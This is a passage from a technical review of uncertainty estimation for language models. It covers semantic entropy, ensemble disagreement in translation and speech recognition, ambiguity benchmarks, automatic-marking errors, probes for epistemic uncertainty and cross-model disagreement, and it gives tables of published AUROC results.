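| Small network trained on the model's internal states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

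Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous data as close to random. That is fair for MAQA, where scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across all models and methods. Scores on AmbigQA ranged from 0.56 to 0.67, which is weak but better than guessing. The method in the third row was designed for questions with several answers but did little better than the others.

The scores fell as the variety of valid answers increased. On the questions with the most variety, many scores ranked the models' ignorance in the wrong order, as expected from the argument about equally valid answers.

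Tomov and colleagues also compared four sizes of Gemma 3, and this result bears directly on whether findings from small models apply to larger ones. The table shows how well semantic entropy did:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

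Semantic entropy works better as models grow when questions have one right answer, but on MAQA, where questions have several, it gets worse until it is barely better than chance. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often haven't learned any of the valid answers and their outputs vary widely, so high entropy does indicate a lack of knowledge. They suggest that larger models have learned more of the valid answers, so their entropy increasingly reflects the real variety among those answers. Someone who tested only on TriviaQA would conclude that the method improves with scale. Performance on AmbigQA changes little with model size, however, so the decline may depend on how much the valid answers to a question vary.

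The weakest part of the study is its definition of the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" gives a valid answer every time, but the benchmark measures its failure to answer "Anna" a third of the time as a lack of knowledge. Models trained to follow instructions often settle on a single answer, so they score worse on the benchmark even though they may have learned all the valid answers. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would match the frequencies in their training text, even with unlimited data.

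They also treated their estimated distributions as uncertain to allow for errors, and most of the scores fell further, which they take as support for their conclusion. But noise in the reference makes any score look worse, so the result can't show how much of the original drop came from the methods.

### Later studies of the same problem

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided the question of true frequencies by counting any valid answer as correct. They also made a closer comparison than the one between TriviaQA and MAQA, whose questions differ in more than the number of valid answers. They started from questions with several answers and wrote three versions of each:

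- one with extra detail, so that only one answer is right;
- one that asks for any single valid answer;
- one that leaves out essential information, so that a good reply has to ask for clarification.

After people had checked the questions, 539 sets of three remained. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when one discards the most uncertain ones, up to 75% of the total. A value of 0 means no better than discarding at random, and 1 means as good as possible. The table shows averages over the five models:

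| Uncertainty score | One valid answer | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Semantic density (compares the answer's meaning with other samples) | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.61 | 0.26 |

All 16 scores got worse with several valid answers, but all stayed well above zero. This confirms that the number of valid answers matters even when the subject matter is the same. It also suggests that "close to random" is too strong if the goal is to predict errors. A model that always says "Elsa" is confident and correct in this test, while Tomov and colleagues would count it as confident and ignorant. The two studies therefore measure different things, and the better results come from the easier test.

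Several valid answers raise uncertainty scores even when nothing is wrong. The versions with missing information caused the opposite failure. The models hardly ever asked for clarification and usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. An unclear question can therefore leave the scores low when they should be high.

If the problem is unknown variety, telling the system which questions are ambiguous should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried this with small networks that predict errors from uncertainty scores. One of their designs uses separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, with Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy, human ambiguity labels raised the quality measure from 0.42 to 0.47. (This is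 a version of the measure that Goloburda and colleagues used.)

Labels predicted by a classifier raised it further, to 0.51, which is surprising because the classifier is often wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity carries more information than a yes/no label. The classifier also draws on many features of the model's output, so its predictions may reflect other signs of error. A result on TriviaQA supports this second explanation. The reference labels lowered the quality of a score based on repeated prompting from 0.204 to 0.196, but the predicted labels raised it to 0.568. The human labels on AmbigQA are therefore better evidence that knowing about ambiguity helps, and the gain from them was modest.

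An earlier study by Yang and colleagues (2025), who created MAQA, seems to contradict these results. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, it found that entropy and the consistency of answers remained robust when questions had several answers. But Yang and colleagues asked the models to list all the valid answers at once. If every complete reply contains the same list, the replies differ much less from one another, and the remaining differences are more likely to come from epistemic uncertainty. That may explain why entropy did better in their tests.

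TriviaQA, a standard test with one right answer per question, may contain more ambiguous questions than researchers assume. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, but their own results imply a much higher share among the questions they tested. Qwen3-14B was right on 75.9% of the questions labelled unambiguous, 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if nearly half of the questions were labelled ambiguous. A language model assigned these labels, so the true share is uncertain.

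### Errors in automatic marking

Automatic marking, the second advantage of questions with one right answer, also has limits. The simplest method checks whether the model's answer matches the key exactly, so it would reject "$0.10" if the key is "10 cents". Other methods measure how many words the answer and the key share, or use a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often don't state their marking rule, and that people compare their results even though the rules differ.

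The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Staliūnaitė and colleagues marked the same answers with a small language model and with AlignScore, a program that checks factual consistency. One accepted "2001" where the key said "2001 fiscal year", and the other rejected it. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers marked correct was:

| Question set | Language model as marker | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
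| TriviaQA | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| AmbigQA | 52.6% | 33.2% |

The two markers' totals are nearly the same on trivia but differ by 19 percentage points on AmbigQA, where an uncertainty score would therefore have to predict a very different set of errors depending on the marker.

Random marking errors make every uncertainty score look worse. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and an uncertainty score detects them with an AUROC of 0.90. If the marker mislabels a random 10% of both the right and the wrong answers, the measured AUROC falls to 0.82.

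Errors related to the uncertainty score can instead make it look better than it is, and answer length is an obvious cause. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer has a probability of 81%, but a 20-token answer has a probability of only 12%. A score based on this probability will treat long answers as uncertain, even when they are right.

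Markers that count shared words can have the same bias. Suppose the key is "Paris" and the model replies with a correct ten-word sentence that contains it. The reply includes the whole key, but the key makes up only a tenth of the reply. The F1 score, a common way to combine these two shares, is 0.18 for the sentence and 1 for the one-word reply "Paris". If the pass mark is 0.3, the sentence counts as wrong.

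Suppose a model gives four correct answers, two short and two long. The marker marks the long ones wrong, and the uncertainty score ranks them as the most uncertain. The measured AUROC is a perfect 1, although the model made no mistakes. A marker that favoured long answers would make the same score look worse than it is.

An incomplete answer key can have a similar effect. A model that knows many desert animals will sometimes name one missing from the key, and its answers will vary more than those of a model that knows only the camel. The marker then counts a correct answer as an error, and the higher entropy appears to have predicted it.

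More careful studies can reduce these problems. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark answers and checked its marks against human judgements. They also found that answers were of similar length across their question types, so length is unlikely to explain why the uncertainty scores did worse on questions with several valid answers.

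## How can disagreement be computed over whole texts?

Researchers can compute an ensemble's mutual information exactly on a multiple-choice question, because it has only a few options to sum over. In free text, every possible string of tokens is a separate outcome. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different texts of 20 tokens. The entropy of the averaged prediction is a sum over all of them, and each term requires running the models on that text. Researchers therefore have to estimate the sum from a small sample of texts.

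In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) developed ways to compute an ensemble's disagreement over whole texts and tested them on machine translation and speech recognition.

### Estimating entropy from a few texts

A language model gives a text its probability one token at a time:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

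In translation, every factor also depends on the source sentence. Entropy follows a similar chain rule. The entropy of a whole text is the entropy of the first token, plus the average entropy of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and the second token is certain after A but has two equally likely values after B. The entropy is then 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

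Longer texts have too many possible beginnings to average over, so researchers estimate entropy from a sample of texts the model generates. One estimate follows the definition of entropy and averages −log P(text) over the sample. The other computes the entropy of the full next-token distribution at every position in each sampled text. Both approach the correct value as the sample grows, but with few samples the position-by-position estimate depends less on which texts happen to be drawn. Malinin and Gales divide both estimates by text length, because longer texts would otherwise tend to look more uncertain.

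Random sampling would need too many texts, so Malinin and Gales used beam search, which builds up several texts at once and keeps only the most probable at each step. They kept 5 texts for translation and 20 for speech recognition. Beam search finds each text only once, however probable it is, so they weighted the texts by probability. They could also even out the weights with a temperature setting. At a temperature of 10, two texts with probabilities of 40% and 10% get weights of 53% and 47% instead of 80% and 20%. More even weights helped detect unfamiliar inputs in translation but made detection worse in speech recognition. They suggest this is because a sentence can have several good translations but only one correct transcription.

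### Estimating disagreement between members

Mutual information over whole texts needs one more step, because it compares each member with the ensemble:

1. Pick a member at random and let it write a text.
2. Compute the text's probability under that member, and its average probability under all the members.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

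Suppose an ensemble has two members, and a text has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the member that generated it and 10⁻¹² under the other. The average of the two probabilities is about half of 10⁻⁸. The probability under the generating member is therefore about twice the average, so the text contributes about log₂ 2 = 1 bit to the disagreement estimate.

This takes extra computation because each member has to generate its own texts. A faster method samples texts from the whole ensemble and averages the mutual information at each token. This average doesn't converge to the mutual information over whole texts as the sample grows, because it compares the members' predictions after partial texts that the ensemble generated, which some members might never have generated themselves.

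Malinin and Gales therefore introduced reverse mutual information. It is the logarithm of the ensemble's probability for a text divided by a member's probability, averaged over the members and over texts generated by the ensemble. Those texts are enough to estimate it correctly. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 90% and 10%, reverse mutual information is 0.74 bits and ordinary mutual information is 0.53. Both are zero when all the members agree, but reverse mutual information has no upper limit and can become very large if one member gives almost no probability to a text that is likely under the ensemble. It also doesn't fit the usual split of total uncertainty into two parts.

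The members' probabilities can be averaged either token by token or over whole texts. Suppose one member always writes "New York" and another always writes "Los Angeles". Averaging token by token gives both members equal weight in predicting what follows "New", although the second would never have written that word. With averaging over whole texts, only the first member counts after "New". Averaging over whole texts matches the definition of uncertainty over texts, but averaging token by token gave slightly better translations and usually better uncertainty scores, for reasons Malinin and Gales could not explain.

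### Ensembles for translation and speech

They trained ten translation models from English to German, ten from English to French, and six speech recognition models. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, so each group was a full deep ensemble rather than copies of one pretrained model. The translation models were standard transformers with roughly 200 million parameters, trained on 4.5 million English-German and 40.8 million English-French sentence pairs. The speech models were trained on 960 hours of people reading books aloud.

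BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The German ensemble scored 30.1 and a single model scored 28.8. Most of the improvement came from the first four to six members.

In the first test, Malinin and Gales ranked the outputs by uncertainty and replaced the most uncertain ones with the human reference. A score of 0 means average quality rose no faster than with random replacement, and 100 means it rose as fast as possible.

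| Test data | Total uncertainty, from text probability | Total uncertainty, from entropy at each position | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 65.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Harder read speech | 71.7 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Recorded meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 63.5 |
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 25.9 | 32.4 |

Total uncertainty predicted errors better than disagreement did, as it often had on the small text classifiers. But for translation, the method of estimating total uncertainty mattered a great deal. Entropy at each position includes the probability of words the model did not choose, many of which would have been acceptable. The probability of the chosen text measures doubt about that text alone.

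All the scores were lower for translation than for speech. Malinin and Gales attribute this partly to BLEU, because a good translation can share few words with the reference. They say human ratings would be a better but more expensive test.

The second test measured how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs. These are the AUROCs when the scores use all the texts that beam search kept:

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty, from text probability | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
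|---|---|---|---|
| *Speech recognition* | | | |
| Harder read speech | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Recorded meetings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| French speech | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *English-to-German translation* | | | |
| Transcripts of read speech | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| English with the words shuffled | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| French sentences | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| German sentences | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

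When the translation models received French sentences, they often copied the French words with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower than on ordinary English, and using it to detect the French gave an AUROC of 0.22, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ensemble members still disagreed more than usual about the probabilities of these outputs, and reverse mutual information, which measures this disagreement, detected most of the French. This is strong evidence that disagreement over generated text can reveal a lack of knowledge when total uncertainty does not.

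However, disagreement had this advantage only on inputs that no translator should receive. The transcripts were a much milder change, and on them disagreement did hardly any better than total uncertainty. In speech recognition, all the scores also did about equally well, as one would expect when each recording has one right transcription.

### Dropout in a translation model

A related experiment used Monte Carlo dropout instead of an ensemble. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, ran a German-to-English translation model several times with random units switched off. They compared each pair of translations using BLEU and measured disagreement as

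(1 − BLEU)²

added up over all pairs, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair with a BLEU of 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a pair with 0.2 contributes 0.64. The system then outputs the translation that agrees most with the others.

They trained the model on 4.6 million sentence pairs and then gave it 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares many words with German, but the model produced different nonsense each time it translated the same sentence. On a scale where complete disagreement is 10,000, the average score ranged from about 4,800 for the shortest outputs to 7,000 for the longest. For German it stayed between 1,500 and 2,800, so length doesn't explain the difference. Disagreement also helped pick out good translations of German. The 20% with the least disagreement had a BLEU score of 42.9, while a random 20% scored 32.1.

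On familiar sentences, however, the model's own confidence score did slightly better than dropout disagreement when the training set was large. Xiao and colleagues found that dropout disagreement did better when there were only 50,000 training pairs. This makes sense if disagreement measures missing knowledge, because a model trained on millions of similar sentences is missing less.

Malinin and Gales used BLEU to compare their ensemble's translations in pairs, and got an AUROC of only 0.47 on French sentences, probably because the members copied the sentences. If every member copies the same sentence, the texts are nearly identical even when the members give them different probabilities. Comparing only the texts therefore detects ignorance when it makes a model's output erratic, but not when it makes every member behave the same way.

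### Is translation open-ended?

These experiments are exceptions to the claim that researchers tested epistemic uncertainty only on closed-form tasks. The models wrote whole sentences, and Malinin and Gales compared fully separate networks, which almost nobody can afford to do with large language models. Translation is a stronger exception than speech recognition, which still has one right answer, though a long one.

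But translation is much more constrained than free writing. The source sentence determines almost all of the output's meaning, leaving mainly a choice of wording and word order. Every test sentence also has a human reference translation, and the sentences in the main English test set average 27 words. A request for an essay about Vänern leaves open which facts to include, how to arrange them and how long the essay should be.

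These studies also did not change the field's main focus. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still concentrate on classification and treat uncertainty in large language models as an emerging adjacent area.

### Wording and meaning

None of these disagreement scores distinguishes a difference in wording from a difference in meaning. If one member always writes "Vänern is in Sweden" and the other always writes "Sweden is where Vänern lies", the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two members. If the other member always wrote "Vänern is in Norway" instead, it would still be 1 bit. BLEU rates the contradictory pair as more similar than the pair that agrees, because it counts shared sequences of words. The contradictory pair shares "Vänern is in", while the other pair shares no sequence longer than one word.

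The two ensemble members that agree about the lake have not learned how often people use each wording, but users rarely care about this kind of uncertainty.

The problem grows with length, because small differences in style add up. Suppose two members agree on every fact, but one chooses "while" over "whereas" 60% of the time and the other 40%. One such choice gives only 0.03 bits of mutual information. With 200 independent choices, the member that wrote a text can almost always be identified, and the mutual information exceeds 0.98 bits. Dividing by length lowers the score, but it still comes entirely from style.

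### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this problem by computing entropy over meanings instead of texts. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Give the model the same question several times and sample an answer each time.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.
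3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

A second, smaller model predicts whether one answer entails the other. Its input includes the question as well as both answers, because the word "Sweden" alone is not a claim. Each new answer only has to be compared with one answer from each existing group. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the grouping was about 93% accurate on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

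A simpler version replaces the probabilities in step 3 with counts, so it also works when a developer gives outsiders only the text. Suppose a model answers "Which country is Vänern in?" ten times:

| Answer | Number of samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Sweden" | 4 | Sweden |
| "It's in Sweden" | 2 | Sweden |
| "Vänern lies in Sweden" | 1 | Sweden |
| "Norway" | 2 | Norway |
| "Finland" | 1 | Finland |

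If each wording counts as a different answer, the shares are 40%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%, and the entropy is 2.12 bits. Grouping the wordings by meaning gives shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, with an entropy of 1.16 bits. If all five wordings had meant Sweden, the grouped entropy would have been zero.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model gives some meaning a probability of 5%, it has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" 70% and "Norway" 30%. At half the normal temperature these become 84% and 16%, and the entropy drops from 0.88 to 0.62 bits, although the model itself hasn't changed.

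Grouping can also fail when one answer is more precise than another. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" doesn't entail the exact date, so the two go into separate groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this made correct answers look uncertain.

### The tests of semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, much larger than the translation models. They chose question answering because answers are easier to mark than summaries. With the largest model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model was right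 and 3.9 when it was wrong.

The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. The models answered in whole sentences, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the answer key. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a small classifier trained on its internal states scored 0.69.

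This shows that grouping by meaning makes entropy a better predictor of errors. The answers were longer than usual, but they weren't open-ended, because each question still had a reference answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried longer texts, using biographies that the 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. If GPT-4 generated a sentence again, the new version might be about a person's job when the first was about their family, so comparing the versions would not work. Instead, a program split the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote six questions about each. GPT-4 answered every question three times, and the program computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. People had marked 45 of the claims as false, and semantic entropy detected them better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true. One of those methods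 did slightly better when the system could reject more than 20% of the claims.

This was an early test on the kind of free text people ask chatbots to write, but it was small, and claims from the same biography are not independent. It also avoided the difficulty of open-ended text by turning the biographies into short questions with one right answer. It could show whether GPT-4 had a date wrong, but not whether its choice of what to include reflected a gap in its knowledge.

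### Errors that a model repeats

All of these tests sampled answers from one model at a time. Kuhn and colleagues thought an ensemble would probably do better, but wrote that training several large models often costs too much. Other papers made the same simplification, including *MARS* (2024), which introduces another uncertainty score for generated text.

Using a single model changes what the score measures. In the usual decomposition, the entropy of one member belongs to the aleatoric term, and mutual information is always zero with only one member. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classifies semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty over meanings. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but say their method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Both descriptions can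 be correct for questions with one right answer, but not for questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy did poorly on questions of the second kind.

The opposite failure occurs when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten answers place Vänern in Norway, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if every answer were right. More samples wouldn't help, because they would come from the same model. A separately trained model might answer "Sweden" and reveal the mistake, unless it had learned the same error.

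Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model might name a different protein each time someone asks what a drug targets. They do not claim to detect misconceptions learned from training data or systematic errors in reasoning.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" argues that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat methods that can also detect other kinds. The argument is indirect, since those methods may be weak at detecting every kind of error. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.79 also doesn't show how many of the missed errors were repeated mistakes and how many came from poor grouping or too few samples.

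## Can ignorance be told apart from legitimate variety in open-ended text?

In open-ended text, nobody knows how much a perfect model's output would vary. Researchers therefore compare a model instead with a larger model, other models of similar size, altered copies of itself, or its own other answers.

### Labels from a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues made an early direct attempt to separate ignorance from legitimate variety in unrestricted text, one token at a time. They ran a small and a large model on the same text and selected the tokens where the small model was uncertain. If the large model was confident about a token, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because a better model could reduce it. If the large model was also uncertain, they called the small model's uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

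A small model's uncertainty about which country Lake Vänern is in would count as epistemic if the larger model gave a high probability to "Sweden". On Wikipedia text, the tokens that only the larger model could predict tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to predict these labels from the small model alone. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe this simple can predict when a larger model would be confident, the small model's activations must already contain information about whether the next token is knowable.

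The main experiments paired LLaMA models of 7 billion parameters with ones of 30 or 65 billion, and a Pythia model of 1.4 billion with one of 12 billion. The text came from about 72,000 Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended. This mattered because a large model that had memorised a passage would be confident about every word in it, including words that could easily have been different.

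### Blocking the shortcuts

A probe could predict the labels without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Large and small models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so the small model's entropy alone is a good guide to the large model's. The preceding token also gives a lot away, since almost any model is uncertain after a full stop. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore filtered the tokens:

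1. Keep only tokens for which the small model's entropy lies in a narrow band, by default 2 to 3 bits. This is the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
2. Label a token epistemic if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric-like if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard all other tokens.
3. For each preceding token, randomly discard examples from the more common class until the two classes are about equal.

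A model's entropy is roughly 0.2 bits when it gives one token a probability of 97% and another 3%. For step 3, suppose the word "in" comes before 300 epistemic tokens and 100 aleatoric-like ones. Discarding about 200 of the epistemic tokens leaves about 100 of each kind, so "in" no longer helps predict which kind comes next.

The filtering worked for the LLaMA pairs, where the best classifier based only on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 on Wikipedia (chance is 0.5). A stronger baseline, which retrained the small model's last layer to imitate the large model's predictions and then used the new entropy, reached 0.63 and 0.66.

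### How well the probe worked

The table shows the AUROC of linear probes trained only on Wikipedia articles. The last three columns show results on kinds of text that were not in the training data.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament proceedings | Stack Exchange forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
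| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Ahdritz and colleagues summarise these results as above 0.9 across models and datasets, and above 0.8 when a probe is applied to a new kind of text, such as code. The second claim is somewhat generous, because four of the nine scores on new kinds of text are below 0.8. But all nine are well above the 0.51 to 0.61 that the small model's entropy scored on the same text, so the probes learned more than the vocabulary of Wikipedia.

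Some of what the probes learned may still be shallow. In the Pythia model, even the first layer's activations held enough information to classify tokens, and the researchers treat that layer as a rough upper limit on what simple word patterns can achieve. Dates and names follow recognisable patterns, so a probe could learn that a fact usually comes next without detecting whether the model has learned that fact.

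The scores also come from an easy version of the task, because step 2 removes every borderline token. With those tokens included, the AUROC on Wikipedia fell to between 0.80 and 0.85, and about three-quarters of the classifications were right.

Ordinary text is even harder, because the large model is rarely confident about tokens in this band. Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on unbalanced data, using probes trained to predict the large model's entropy directly. When one probe predicted an entropy below 1 bit, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 14% of the tokens that were actually below 1 bit. A writing tool based on it would raise few false alarms but miss most of the gaps in the model's knowledge.

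A trained probe needs only one model, so it is much more convenient than an ensemble. But it may not be the better measure, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later found that ensemble disagreement outperformed a hidden-state probe in their larger models.

### The repetition test

Ahdritz and colleagues also looked for a method that needs no large model, even for training. Their idea was that a model that lacks a fact should readily copy it from a hint, while a model that has learned that many words can follow should stay uncertain after seeing one of them. The test works as follows:

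1. Take the model's most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a new input from the original text, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again.
3. Run the model on this input and compute the entropy of its next-token prediction.
4. Use the lowest entropy over all the candidates as the score. A low score suggests epistemic uncertainty.

If the input already contains "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", a model that previously lacked the fact should give "Sweden" a high probability. If the input contains "Vänern is a", the model should still give some probability to "the" and "located" as the word after "Vänern is".

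They first checked that a transformer can behave this way. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could memorise, and the others got a new random answer every time. The first digit of each question showed which kind it was. After training, the model copied answers from its input, even wrong ones, for questions with a fixed answer, and ignored them for questions with random answers.

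On real text the effect was weaker. The test's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. For the 30-billion-parameter model it was only 0.61. The test failed on the Pythia models, scoring about 0.54, because they repeated whatever was in the input regardless of the kind of uncertainty. Removing the document marker also lowered a LLaMA score from 0.68 to 0.56. A model's tendency to copy therefore depends on details of its training format as well as on what it has learned.

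### When the larger model lacks the fact too

The labels are the weakest part of this work. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the aleatoric-like class as a catch-all. It contains tokens with real variety, tokens with both kinds of uncertainty, and tokens where both models lack the same fact.

One of their examples stops partway through the birth and death dates of Anastas Ngjela, who was born in 1934. The larger model's prediction of the next text was uncertain, so the uncertainty was labelled aleatoric, although the dates of a person's life are facts. The repetition test classified it as epistemic, which was arguably right but was scored as an error.

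The labels can also count legitimate variety as ignorance if the larger model has memorised a passage, because its confidence makes ordinary stylistic choices look like facts. Using new articles reduces this risk, but they can still contain quotations and stock phrases that the model has memorised. A larger reference model would have learned more facts but might also have memorised more text. The results with 30 and 65 billion parameters were nearly the same, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

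Even with better labels, the method would miss the small model's confident errors, because it considers only tokens on which that model is uncertain. Ahdritz and colleagues assume that such errors are rare because language models are fairly well calibrated.

### Disagreement in meaning between models

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) mainly target confident mistakes, which semantic entropy can miss. Their method compares the answers of several models by meaning and needs only the generated text, so it also works on closed models.

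A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the similarity of their lists. The method then computes two averages. Self-similarity compares a model's answers with each other, and cross-similarity compares them with answers from a set of other models. The uncertainties are:

aleatoric = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic = self-similarity − cross-similarity

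total = aleatoric + epistemic = 1 − cross-similarity

These invented values show what the formulas do:

| Answers | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model always says "Sweden" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every model names desert animals at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| This model always says "Norway", the others "Sweden" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
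| This model always says "Elsa", the others "Anna" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The method handles the desert animals correctly, because each model's answers vary as much as the group's do. But it gives the last two rows the same score, although "Norway" is a mistake and "Elsa" is one of two valid answers.

Hamidieh and colleagues used five chat models from different developers (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model marked the answers against reference answers. For a fair comparison, both methods used ten answers; the cross-model method took two from each of the five models, and the single-model method took all ten from one. Using noisy copies of one model instead of different models generally gave smaller improvements, which fits earlier findings about variations around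 a single solution.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models. The published averages for translation conflict with the results for individual models, so the translation row is calculated from the individual results.

| Task | Aleatoric only | Epistemic only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation (WMT16) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
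| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Partly ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ-open) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Questions about scientific papers (QASPER) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
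| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Total uncertainty was better than the aleatoric term on every task. It also raised the AUROC for two larger closed models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, the epistemic term alone was barely better than guessing on six of the ten tasks. The total is 1 minus the cross-similarity, because the self-similarity cancels out. The best score therefore measures how much a model's answers differ from those of other models. The results show that this is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

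Better evidence for the epistemic term comes from the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric score, about which each model seemed most certain. Among these, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Drawing more samples from one model could not reveal these mistakes. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93.

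Hamidieh and colleagues find that their epistemic term works best when a question has one correct answer, because models then agree when they are right and usually make different mistakes when they are wrong. Across tasks, the term's AUROC had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap between the questions that different models answered correctly, and −0.72 with how much one could gain by picking the best model for each question. These correlations rest on very few tasks, but the mechanism is plausible, since if only one model gets a question right, its answer is the one that differs from the rest.

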